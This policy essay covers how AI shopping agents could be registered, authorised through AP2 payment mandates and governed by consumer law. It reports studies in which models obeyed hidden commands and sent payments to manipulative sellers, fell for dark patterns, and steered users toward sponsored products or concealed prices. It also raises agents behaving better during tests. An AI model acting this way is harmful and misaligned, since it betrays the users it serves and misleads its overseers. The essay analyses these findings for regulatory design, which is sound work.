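Under Hadfield's proposal, lawmakers would first decide who is responsible for an agent. That could be its user, its developer or, if agents ever gain legal personhood, the agent itself. Each agent would then carry a lasting public identifier linking it to whoever is responsible. Businesses would have to check that an agent was validly registered before dealing with it. Hadfield proposes a similar duty for companies that buy advanced AI models, and compares it with employers' duty, enforced by penalties, to check that new workers may work in the country. The government could revoke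 an agent's registration if the agent broke the law or its training didn't meet required standards.

Suppose an agent runs an online lamp shop and keeps selling lamps that catch fire. The government revokes its registration, and within hours its wholesaler, warehouse and payment company have checked the register and stopped dealing with it. The software may still be running on a server that nobody can find, but it can no longer buy stock or take money. This works only if businesses keep checking the register after they open the agent's account.

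Revocation would be hardest to use against the biggest provider. If a regulator had revoked Muse's registration in late November 2026, when Muse placed about half of agent orders, shoppers would have lost the agent handling their returns, and shops would have lost orders. Meta could therefore reasonably expect a regulator to hesitate. The law should allow smaller steps, such as blocking new purchases while the agent finishes processing refunds.

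### What an identifier contains

Millions of people can use the same agent software, but each running copy has its own user, memory and permissions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2025) calls each copy an instance. If hidden instructions on a web page take over one traveller's instance of Muse, the airline needs to block that instance without blocking other travellers'.

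At a minimum, an agent's identifier is a unique number for one instance, protected by cryptography so that nobody can fake it. The agent can also be linked to a person or company whose identity has been checked, which Chan and colleagues call "identity binding". They compare this with a car's number plate, which doesn't show passers-by the driver's name. The link to an agent doesn't have to be public either. An identifier can also carry certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent may use or how much it may do without approval. A certificate should cover only what someone can check, and nobody can yet promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

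*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that identifiers could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Making these links gets harder when an agent creates other agents to do parts of a job. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give each of these sub-agents its own identifier, with a verifiable link back to its parent. A courier hired by the lamp shop's delivery agent could then follow the link to the shop.

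Current identifiers fall short because most work in only one place. A login token identifies an agent to a single website, and several users may share an internet address. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore separates local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. Engineers haven't settled who should issue global identifiers. In *A2A-Auth* (2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), each identifier is unique within a "trust domain". Another IETF draft would do without central identity providers. Such drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, so lawmakers would be unwise to write either into a statute.

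Many agents need no identifier. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argues that the case for identifiers is strongest for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people. These would include Muse, which makes purchases, but not an agent that sorts its user's photographs.

### How an agent proves what its user approved

A shop can know who runs an agent without knowing whether the user agreed to a particular purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for proving that the user agreed. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for an agent buying a pair of limited-edition gold trainers while its user is away.

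The agent first drafts a "mandate", a digital permission that names the shoes, the shop and a maximum price of $200. The user reads and approves it on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. The approval adds a digital signature that anyone can check and that stops matching if someone alters the mandate. The mandate also names a cryptographic key belonging to the agent, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the key. In the sample, the mandate expires after an hour.

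The agent then finds the shoes for $199. The shop signs a description of the order, and the agent signs a second mandate accepting exactly that order. The shop checks the order against the user's limits on items and sellers, and the company supplying the payment details checks the price and the payee. If the agent had chosen different shoes or a price of $250, one of these checks would have failed. Here both checks pass, so the sale goes through, and the shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

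AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the agent itself as "a potential attacker". It assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from fooling a language model, so it limits the damage a fooled agent can do. The agent may still choose badly within its limits, but it can't spend $2,000 if its spending limit is lower.

The mandates and receipts record what the user allowed, what the shop offered, what the agent accepted and how much it paid. This would help a provider disprove a false claim from a user who had changed their mind. But the records don't show how the agent searched, so they wouldn't reveal whether it had ignored the same shoes at $150 because another shop paid commission.

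A mandate also protects a traveller who wants to fly on Friday from a Saturday ticket only if it specifies the day in a form that a computer can check. AP2's standard date limit applies to the payment date, not the departure date. The mandate could instead list the acceptable flights, or airlines could agree on a new kind of limit, which AP2 allows.

Methods for cancelling a permission are less developed. AP2 recommends that mandates expire quickly and that agents let users manage active ones. But a mandate can allow repeated payments, such as one a month for a year, and a user who no longer trusts the agent shouldn't have to ask that agent to cancel. Lawmakers could require banks and digital wallets to offer their own cancel button and to refuse any later payment under a cancelled mandate.

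### How shops recognise approved agents

AP2 leaves shops to decide which agents to trust. Visa and Mastercard have begun to make that decision easier. In *Securing agentic commerce*, a post for Cloudflare, Lohe and Allen explain that an agent must register with the card network, which publishes the agent's key in a directory. The agent then signs its requests to a shop's website. Each signature includes an expiry time, a code that works only once and a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare looks up the key and checks the signature for the shop. If a fraudster copies an old request and sends it again, the check fails because the agent has already used its code. The signatures also work on ordinary web pages, where agents now place most of their orders.

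Visa and Mastercard each started with their own directory, and these directories are already private registers. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* refers to "Visa-approved AI agents", and the first version of the protocol applied only to Visa's network. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, also provides signed evidence that an agent stayed within its user's instructions. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is now developing shared standards that draw on both AP2 and Mastercard's draft. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without them, protocols will represent a user's consent in different ways.

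### What private systems leave to public law

Private systems can check signatures, enforce spending limits, expel a dishonest agent from a network and settle disputes between their members by contract. Companies are already doing all this without legislation, and governments have little reason to design the cryptography themselves.

But contracts don't bind outsiders, which is Hadfield's main reason for wanting a public register. If one of the agent's lamps burns down a neighbour's house, the neighbour has no right to ask Visa who ran the shop, because the neighbour never agreed to Visa's rules. A card network can also expel an agent only from its own network, so the lamp shop could keep selling through another card network or by bank transfer. Only public law can settle who is liable, order a company to reveal a customer's name or require every bank to refuse an agent.

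Public law also matters because the companies writing the standards compete with one another and with outsiders. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on agent authentication, with co-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Amazon, which blocks Muse from its own shop, therefore helps lead the group deciding how agents prove they are trustworthy. Amazon's role isn't evidence of abuse, and an open standard could help its rivals too. Vaughn (2026), in *FIDO Alliance Bets That Architecture Can Do What Regulation Hasn’t*, observes that technical security differs from consumer trust. Governments could accept private directories as proof of registration if the directories published their entry criteria and allowed rejected providers to appeal.

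### Agents that pass as people

A more basic problem with a duty to check registration is that a shop may not know its customer is an agent. An agent that works through a browser and enters its user's name and card can look much like the user. Chan and colleagues report that the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots are unreliable. Sites could also flag visitors who act faster than people, but an agent can slow down. To be certain, shops would have to make every customer prove their identity, including the more than 99% who aren't agents.

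Checks make more sense where businesses already identify their customers. A bank could check the register when it opens an account for an agent's business, and a payment company could check it before letting an agent accept cards. The lamp shop would need at least one of these services, unless it traded only in cryptocurrency. Small retailers wouldn't have to check anything. The rule would miss an unregistered agent shopping with its user's card, but the user can already be traced through the card.

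Registration would therefore help most with agents that run their own businesses, which are still rare. A simple register of providers could start now at low cost, and the duty to check it could wait until such businesses were common enough to cause real losses.

### Licensing private regulators

A register identifies who is responsible for an agent but doesn't show whether the agent works well. Governments struggle to write quality standards for agents because AI companies hold most of the technical knowledge and change their products faster than legislators can amend rules. If governments leave the details of these standards to industry, companies decide how much risk the public should accept.

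Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" as a way round both problems. The government sets a target, such as fewer accidents per mile than human drivers have. It licenses several private regulators, which work out the tests and technical rules for meeting it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules or face penalties. The government checks whether each regulator's customers are meeting the target, and can suspend or withdraw the regulator's licence if they aren't.

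For shopping agents, the target might be no more than one wrong booking in 200. One regulator might require a confirmation screen, and another might test every software update on thousands of practice bookings. A provider would choose the regulator whose method suited its product. A regulator that found a cheaper method that worked would win customers, and its competitors would copy the method. That could lower the fixed costs that make certification hard on small providers.

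The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, is a partial precedent. It writes rules, which a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve, and it fines its members and can expel them from the market. But brokers can't choose a competing regulator, and some critics say FINRA has become much like a government agency. Hadfield wants competition because it would attract private money into research on how to test AI, which is still a young science.

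### Whether firms would choose the weakest regulator

Companies that choose and pay their own regulator have a reason to pick a lenient one. This arrangement worked badly for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks selling mortgage-backed bonds paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that offered the best rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

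Privacy seals for websites had a similar problem. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study they cite found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but argues that a regulator loses its whole business if the government withdraws its licence. The rating agencies faced a much weaker threat. The SEC had recognised certain agencies since the 1970s, but Congress did not give it clear powers to supervise them until 2006, and barred it from regulating their rating methods. Three agencies also dominated the market, so removing one would have caused serious disruption.

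The threat of losing a licence works better when failures are likely to be caught, and caught quickly. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra £1 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth £10 million in future profits. If the government checks results every year, leniency loses money on average when the chance of losing the licence is above 10% a year. If failures stay hidden for five years, the regulator collects £5 million first, so leniency loses money on average only if the chance of losing the licence at the end is above 50%.

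Wrong bookings belong in the first category, whereas mortgage bonds belonged in the second because weak ratings did little visible harm while house prices rose. A government could make 10,000 test bookings and cancel them within a day. There would be about 50 errors if a regulator's customers met the one-in-200 target, and about 100 if they made twice as many mistakes. That difference is too large to be chance. With 1,000 bookings, the difference would be about five errors against ten, which could easily be luck. The tests would have to look like ordinary bookings to providers, or their agents might behave better during them. Regulatory markets look much less suitable for rare disasters, because years of good results are weak evidence that the risk is low.

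Hadfield's safeguards include conflict-of-interest rules, several regulators in each field and a right for companies to take their data with them when they switch regulators. Easy switching keeps regulators' prices down, but it also helps a company leave a regulator whose test it has just failed. A company's record of failed tests should therefore follow it to its new regulator. A government could go further and assign each company a regulator at random. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain bonds, but the final law ordered a study first. Random assignment would remove regulators' incentive to please customers, but also much of their incentive to find cheaper methods. Banning a switch for a year after a failed test would preserve more competition than random assignment.

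### What registration could cost

An identifier that follows an agent everywhere can reveal a great deal about its user. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Attackers could also use leaked records to learn which agents are worth hijacking and which websites those agents visit. The public register could reduce these risks by listing only providers, who would keep their users' names private unless a court ordered disclosure.

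AP2 limits what each company sees by sending the order to the shop and the payment details to the payment companies. But one company may play several roles. A shop that processes its own payments could learn that the user had been willing to pay $200 for the trainers, and remember it next time.

AP2 lets a shop rely either on a credential issued to the user, for example by a bank, or on the agent provider's assurance. With a user credential, the user can delegate to any agent, including one from a company the shop has never heard of. If shops rely on providers' assurances, each provider has to win each shop's trust, which is far easier for Google than for a small developer. A government that wants competition should therefore push for user credentials.

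Whoever runs an open-source agent commercially should be the one to register. A volunteer who publishes free code can't know who is using it, and might stop publishing if the law made them responsible for strangers' businesses. Certifying only the big companies wouldn't cover these agents, because users can modify the software and run it themselves.

It is easier to register an agent run from abroad than to sue its provider. Hadfield argues that requiring domestic buyers to check registration would lead foreign developers of AI models to register, because they would otherwise lose access to the domestic market. Lawmakers could do the same for agents and require foreign providers to name a local representative who accepts legal papers. But a court judgment is worth little if the provider has no money in the country, so the provider should also have to show insurance or leave a deposit. These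 rules would not help someone whose agent buys from an overseas shop that ignores the register.

Registration can also become a way to restrict entry, as Hadfield's own history of it shows. Medieval rulers registered merchant guilds in royal charters that gave the guilds exclusive rights to a trade. The guilds controlled who could join, and the profits went to their members and, through taxes, to the ruler. A modern company register, by contrast, accepts almost anyone who fills in the form.

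A register of agents could start out like a company register and gradually become more like a guild. Hadfield wants the register to support later rules on how developers train agents and what agents may do, and each new condition for registration would make it more like a licence. The FTC registry proposed in the AI AGENT Act would raise the same issue. Lawmakers could make this change harder by requiring each new condition to pass a separate vote and carry an expiry date. They could also set a short deadline for decisions on applications and give existing providers no say in those decisions.

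## Protecting consumers who let an agent buy for them

A traveller can use a registered agent, approve its spending limit with an unforgeable signature, and still end up on a poor flight. The register helps a court find the agent provider and the signature proves what the traveller allowed, but neither affects how the agent chose the flight. Consumer law has traditionally guarded against poor choices by making sellers disclose the facts and by banning tricks, but its drafters assumed that a person would be reading the facts and facing the tricks.

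### Rules written for a person at a screen

Busch calls EU consumer law human-centric, and its disclosure rules are an example. Online sellers must give buyers long standard lists of information, which critics say overwhelm people rather than inform them. An agent can read the whole list and pick out what matters to its user, such as a charge for returning shoes. Busch therefore suggests that sellers give agents richer information in a form that software can read. People who shop for themselves would still need a short version, so this would probably add to sellers' duties rather than replace an existing one.

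Consent to pay is a harder problem. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, buyers must "explicitly acknowledge" that they are taking on an obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button that says so. If the seller skips this step, the order doesn't bind the consumer. Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement for its user. If it can't, a shop that sells headphones to an agent may be unable to hold the customer to the order. But the button is meant to make a person pause before paying, and it no longer does that if an agent's acknowledgement counts.

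An agent that buys through a commerce protocol doesn't use a button, which Busch argues makes it structurally impossible to comply with screen-based rules. Muse does press the button because it clicks through ordinary web pages. The shop then displays everything the law requires, but no person sees it.

Industry-specific rules raise similar questions. EU law makes the "organiser" of a package holiday responsible for the whole package, and Busch asks how terms like this apply when an agent does the booking. Suppose Muse books a flight on one website and a hotel on another for the same trip. If Meta counted as the organiser, it would take on duties like those of a tour operator. If nobody did, the traveller could have less protection than someone who bought the same holiday from a travel agent.

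The EU also restricts dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Busch expects agents to resist some of them, such as countdown timers or a "no" button worded to make the customer feel guilty, but wants more research before anyone relies on this. Agents also have weaknesses that people don't. For example, a seller can make changes to a product photograph that no person would notice but that cause software to identify it as a different product. In July 2026 Busch found no EU provision that protects agents themselves from manipulation.

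### Putting legal duties into the checkout software

Busch's main proposal, "compliance by protocol", is to build consumer law into the technical rules that shops and agents use to trade. Suppose a shopper in Lyon asks an agent to buy headphones. Before the agent could pay, the shop's system would have to send the full price, the seller's identity and the return terms in set fields. The agent would have to send proof that its user had consented. If either message was incomplete, the order would fail. A "withdrawal" message would later serve the same purpose as the button that EU shops must provide for cancelling a purchase.

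The protocols would then enforce much of the law automatically. A small shop could comply by installing standard software, and a regulator could inspect a handful of protocols instead of thousands of websites. But a protocol can only check that a seller has filled in a field, not whether the answer is true or whether the agent considered the return terms when it chose the headphones. Protocol rules also don't apply to agents like Muse that use ordinary web pages.

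Busch also suggests that consumer law should focus more on the moment when someone sets up an agent. A shopper who delegates a year of purchases makes the most important choices on the first day, when they decide what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. That is also a good time to tell them which shops the agent searches and who pays its provider.

### How agents choose between products

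Experiments show more clearly what the law has to guard against. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and sent AI agents to buy from it. They randomly changed each product's position on the page, price, rating, reviews and labels to measure how much each affected the agent's choice. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

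All the models favoured products in the top row, but differed in which columns they favoured. They were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" label and more likely to choose one that the shop had endorsed. Like people, they preferred low prices and high ratings, though some models gave these far more weight than others.

Because agents tend to avoid products labelled as sponsored, a shop has a reason to sell placement in the top row without labelling it. A shop could also endorse whichever product earns it the most. Rules on labelling advertisements therefore still matter when no person sees the advertisement.

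Sellers can influence an agent without deceiving it. When Allouah and colleagues let a seller's own AI make small changes to a product's description, some products gained a large share of sales. A ban on misleading claims wouldn't stop this if the new description was accurate. The agents also tended to concentrate their purchases on a few products, and a model update could change which ones. A small manufacturer could therefore lose many of its customers overnight because Meta updated Muse.

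In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had 100 customer agents order meals and home repairs from 300 business agents in a test market. When the search tool returned the right businesses, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But every model tended strongly to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

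Some of the businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake credentials, false claims of popularity and hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. When faced with hidden commands, GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses.

Dark patterns also work on agents, contrary to what Busch expected. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gave agents 700 tasks on websites with these designs. The designs succeeded in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following the instructions on a page.

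Newer models have fixed some weaknesses but not others. In a later version of their paper, Allouah and colleagues found that agents had got better at simple tasks with one clearly best product. The agents still preferred products in certain positions, including when they received plain text instead of a page, and this preference changed from one model version to the next. Resistance to hidden commands varied widely even among models on sale at the same time. All these tests predate Muse, and the agents of late 2026 run on newer models, so the exact percentages will have changed. A regulator would have to repeat the tests after each major update, because a good result for one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

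### Steering by the agent's own provider

A provider has less reason to fix a bias that earns it money. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper by Britain's CMA, describes this as the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". The CMA warns that as an agent learns more about its user, it can steer them more effectively and in ways that are harder to notice.

Experiments suggest that steering would be easy to arrange. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models in situations where the user's interests conflicted with those of the company running the model. Most models sacrificed the user's interests in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of trials. GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored alternatives during a purchase 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in 24% of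 the comparisons that made the sponsor look bad.

These were general-purpose models, so a provider may be able to make an agent disloyal without special training, just by telling it who pays. The results don't show that any company does this with its shopping agent, but they show that good behaviour in a neutral test is poor evidence of loyalty, because an agent that picks the cheapest flight when no airline is paying may pick another when one is.

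The incentive to steer consumers depends partly on the type of agent. Busch distinguishes agents that belong to a marketplace, independent agents that shop across many websites, and agents built into a phone's or computer's operating system. A marketplace's agent can favour the marketplace's own products without receiving a commission from anyone. Busch worries most about an operating system's agent, because it could become the only way a person shops.

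Competition might not discipline a disloyal agent if users can't easily leave it. The CMA notes that users may be unable to take their preferences and the agent's memory with them. They may also never notice the disloyalty. The CMA expects people who delegate for a long time to get worse at spotting errors, much as drivers who rely on navigation may stop learning the route.

The CMA thinks steering that harms consumers' economic interests probably already breaks British law. It opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI and prefers to guide companies and watch how the market develops. Its case study of an agent that manages a household's shopping and finances includes safeguards such as disclosing commissions, keeping detailed logs and requiring confirmation for risky actions. Whether this is enough depends on how often the CMA can detect steering itself, since few users will report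 it.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, is a regulation that would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. In 2025, Busch argued that the Act should explicitly cover AI agents. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarised Busch's warning that the Act otherwise risked being outdated on arrival.

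The Commission did include them. In *Digitalregeln*, its collection of comments from Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), Germany's Science Media Center lists AI agents among the subjects of the Act's transparency duties. Busch considers the new rules on shopping agents particularly important and says they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Busch also thinks they fill a gap, because neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates agents that buy things.

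The ban on manipulative design is broader than existing law but still centres on people. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 forbids any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It also forbids designs that otherwise materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. A fake countdown timer breaks this rule whether a person or an agent is viewing the page. It is less clear whether a command in invisible text does, because it deceives only the software. A regulator would have to argue that when an agent buys the wrong headphones, its user's economic behaviour has changed. That seems a reasonable reading, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding "or software acting for them".

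The Commission could also deal with new manipulative designs without a new law, since Article 10 lets it add them to a blacklist. Sellers will keep finding new ways to influence agents, so this power may be more useful than any list written in 2026. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread violations across the EU.

Article 10 fits steering by a provider less well. If Muse shows its user a misleading comparison, the screen itself is deceptive, but if it leaves out a cheaper flight without telling its user, the screen may contain nothing false. For such omissions, the general ban on misleading omissions, which the Act would carry over from the 2005 directive, looks more useful.

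The Act's limits on personalised prices are narrow. Article 13 applies where a seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, point out that agents could let consumers stay anonymous. This could stop a seller from exploiting personal information, but Article 13's ban wouldn't apply to a seller that knew nothing about the buyer. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal doesn't contain one.

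Some of Busch's questions belong in other laws. The rule on acknowledging a payment is part of the Consumer Rights Directive, which the Commission proposes to amend separately. The 2005 directive left the validity of contracts to contract law, so its replacement is an awkward place to decide whether an agent's purchase binds its user. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

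The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and all of it is scheduled to be binding by 2030. Existing law will therefore have to cover the years when many people first try an agent.

Consumer groups and retailers have mostly argued about other parts of the Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement issued on the eve of publication. The statement discusses subscriptions, ticket prices and influencers, but not AI agents. According to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations object that the Act would overburden honest shops, and want existing rules better enforced first. They don't discuss agents either.

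The earlier consultation dealt with automation more directly. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that EU law already guarantees transparency and human oversight where companies automate decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty over whether an agent can consent to a payment. The Portuguese consumer group DECO (2025) asked for a right to human review of contracts made by AI, and for limits on automated contracts in areas such as housing, energy and insurance. Strict limits there could cost consumers a lot, because the CMA expects an agent's constant search for better deals to help in markets including energy and insurance.

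### Matching remedies to failures

No single remedy deals with both a dishonest agent and a careless one. The six main options differ in what they prevent, how much trouble they cause the user and how easily a regulator can check them.

| Remedy | Failure it prevents | Cost in convenience | How a regulator could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of commissions | Users don't know that some sellers pay the provider | One more line to read | Compare receipts with the provider's accounts |
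| Ban on paid ranking | Sellers buy a better chance of being chosen | None while shopping, but the agent may charge a fee | Switch payments on and off, and see whether choices change |
| Duty of loyalty | Steering of any kind, including towards the provider's own products | Small, though cautious providers may ask more questions | Run the same test, and look for better offers that the agent skipped |
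| Spending limit | The agent overspends by mistake or under a fraudster's control | The agent stops when a good offer is slightly too expensive | Set up test shops that try to overcharge |
| Confirmation step | The agent picks the wrong product or date | A few seconds per purchase, and a wait if the user is busy | Plant errors and count how many users catch them |
| Cancellation right | The user is stuck with a bad purchase | None beforehand, but a parcel to return afterwards | Buy and cancel, both by hand and through the agent |

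Suppose Muse finds two equally good Friday flights to Denver, one at $310 and one at $340, and the more expensive airline pays a commission of $12. If Muse books the $340 flight, the traveller pays $30 more so that Meta can earn $12. A receipt listing the commission would be far more useful if it also gave the price of the cheapest flight that met the traveller's request. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that, under British guidance, comparison services are already expected to explain how they rank results.

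Disclosing a conflict of interest can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI agent may not respond to disclosure as a human adviser does, but its users may also discount its recommendations too little.

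Banning paid ranking removes the $12, but commissions may still give a provider a reason to steer travellers. If every airline paid Meta 3% of the fare, Meta would earn $10.20 on the more expensive flight and $9.30 on the cheaper one. A flat fee per booking would remove that incentive, but if only some airlines paid it, Meta would still earn more by sending travellers to them.

A provider that can't take money from sellers has to charge its users or find another source of income. Britain banned most commissions for investment advice at the end of 2012, and regulators later worried that people with small savings were going without advice because they wouldn't pay for it directly. Agents cost much less to run than human advisers, so a similar ban for agents might exclude fewer people, but those excluded would tend to have the least to spend.

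A duty of loyalty covers all these arrangements without listing them. Busch calls for "loyalty by design", and model rules from the European Law Institute would make agent providers disclose conflicts of interest. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act would set duties by statute. It focuses on agents for shopping and similar activities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A general duty is weak because a disloyal choice can look like an honest mistake. An agent that favours the top row of a list will sometimes pick an expensive flight even if nobody has paid to influence the choice.

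A regulator could separate the effect of commissions from position bias by running the same requests on a copy of the agent with commissions switched on and off. Shuffling the order of the flights each time would make position bias affect both groups equally. If the agent chose the paying airline 50% of the time without commissions and 56% with them, the difference could still be luck after 500 requests in each group, but that would be very unlikely after 5,000. The test wouldn't require any purchases. Because a provider might tune the copy to pass, the regulator should also compare the copy's choices with those the public version makes for undercover shoppers.

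Spending limits are easier to test because ordinary code enforces them, but a traveller with a $400 limit can still lose $30 on a $340 ticket.

Asking consumers to confirm purchases can catch errors such as a wrong date, but it takes time. Someone whose agent makes 200 purchases a year would spend just over an hour confirming them at 20 seconds each. If the agent asked only about the 20 that were most expensive or hardest to cancel, that would fall to under seven minutes. Regulators should judge confirmation screens by how many errors people catch. If 80 of 100 volunteers notice a deliberately wrong flight date on one provider's screen and only 30 do on another's, the second provider's confirmation step does little to protect consumers.

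Cancellation rights let buyers undo a bad purchase whatever its cause, without having to prove that the agent was disloyal. But sellers bear much of the cost of handling returns and will pass some of it on to all their customers. Agents could raise that cost by ordering three sizes of every shoe and sending two back. Users also can't cancel a purchase they don't know about, so the law should require a notice to the user as well as to the agent. A government could introduce that notice and enforceable spending limits immediately, while its regulator worked out how to test agents for loyalty.

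## Giving users' agents access to large platforms

A loyal agent is of little use on a platform that blocks it. Amazon blocks Muse, so a customer who asks Muse for the cheapest suitcase gets the cheapest one sold outside Amazon. A customer who wants an agent to buy on Amazon may have to use Amazon's own assistant, Alexa.

Amazon has a commercial reason to keep outside agents away. It sold about $56 billion of advertising in 2024, much of it for sponsored listings in its shop, and experiments have found that AI agents tend to avoid products labelled as sponsored. Suppose an order placed by a person brings in $4 of advertising revenue and an order placed by an agent brings in none. Amazon then loses $4 each time a customer buys the same product through an outside agent instead.

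But requiring a platform to admit every agent would raise its costs and the risk of fraud. An agent can check one price thousands of times an hour, and the platform pays for the servers. A fraudster who hijacks a popular agent could place orders from thousands of accounts. A platform can therefore cite security when it blocks agents, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is protecting its customers or its advertising.

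### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking law and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), to win under the federal law Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

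Amazon had a strong precedent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. Under that ruling, a company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the hacking law. Amazon also alleged that Comet posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, and complained that buying by bots "degraded" shopping and customer service, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and argued that an assistant acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

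In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon. She found strong evidence that Comet accessed users' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the order. At a hearing in June, one of its judges suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers. Another said that a 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, Stockopedia reported.

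On 4 August the court sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. McCarthy (2026) describes the reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it is the user who accesses Amazon, through the user's own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for shopping with an agent. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

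The ruling covers only two hacking laws and one product. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, thinks the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. An agent that visits Amazon from its provider's servers might fare worse in court. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

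That footnote could shift the legal risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Customers who let Comet shop for them might be breaking a contract they have never read. Goldman also points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. Amazon might likewise do better with other claims.

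Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling sent the underlying case back to the district court, where Amazon can keep pursuing it. In the meantime, Perplexity can offer Comet to Amazon's customers, but Amazon has no duty to give Comet access and can still try to detect and block it.

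### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The AI AGENT Act would create that duty. Senator Mark Warner published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) links the bill to a similar, earlier attempt by Warner, the ACCESS Act of 2019, which would have opened up large social networks but never passed. Warner is the bill's only sponsor, and it is with the Commerce Committee, according to the official record, U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

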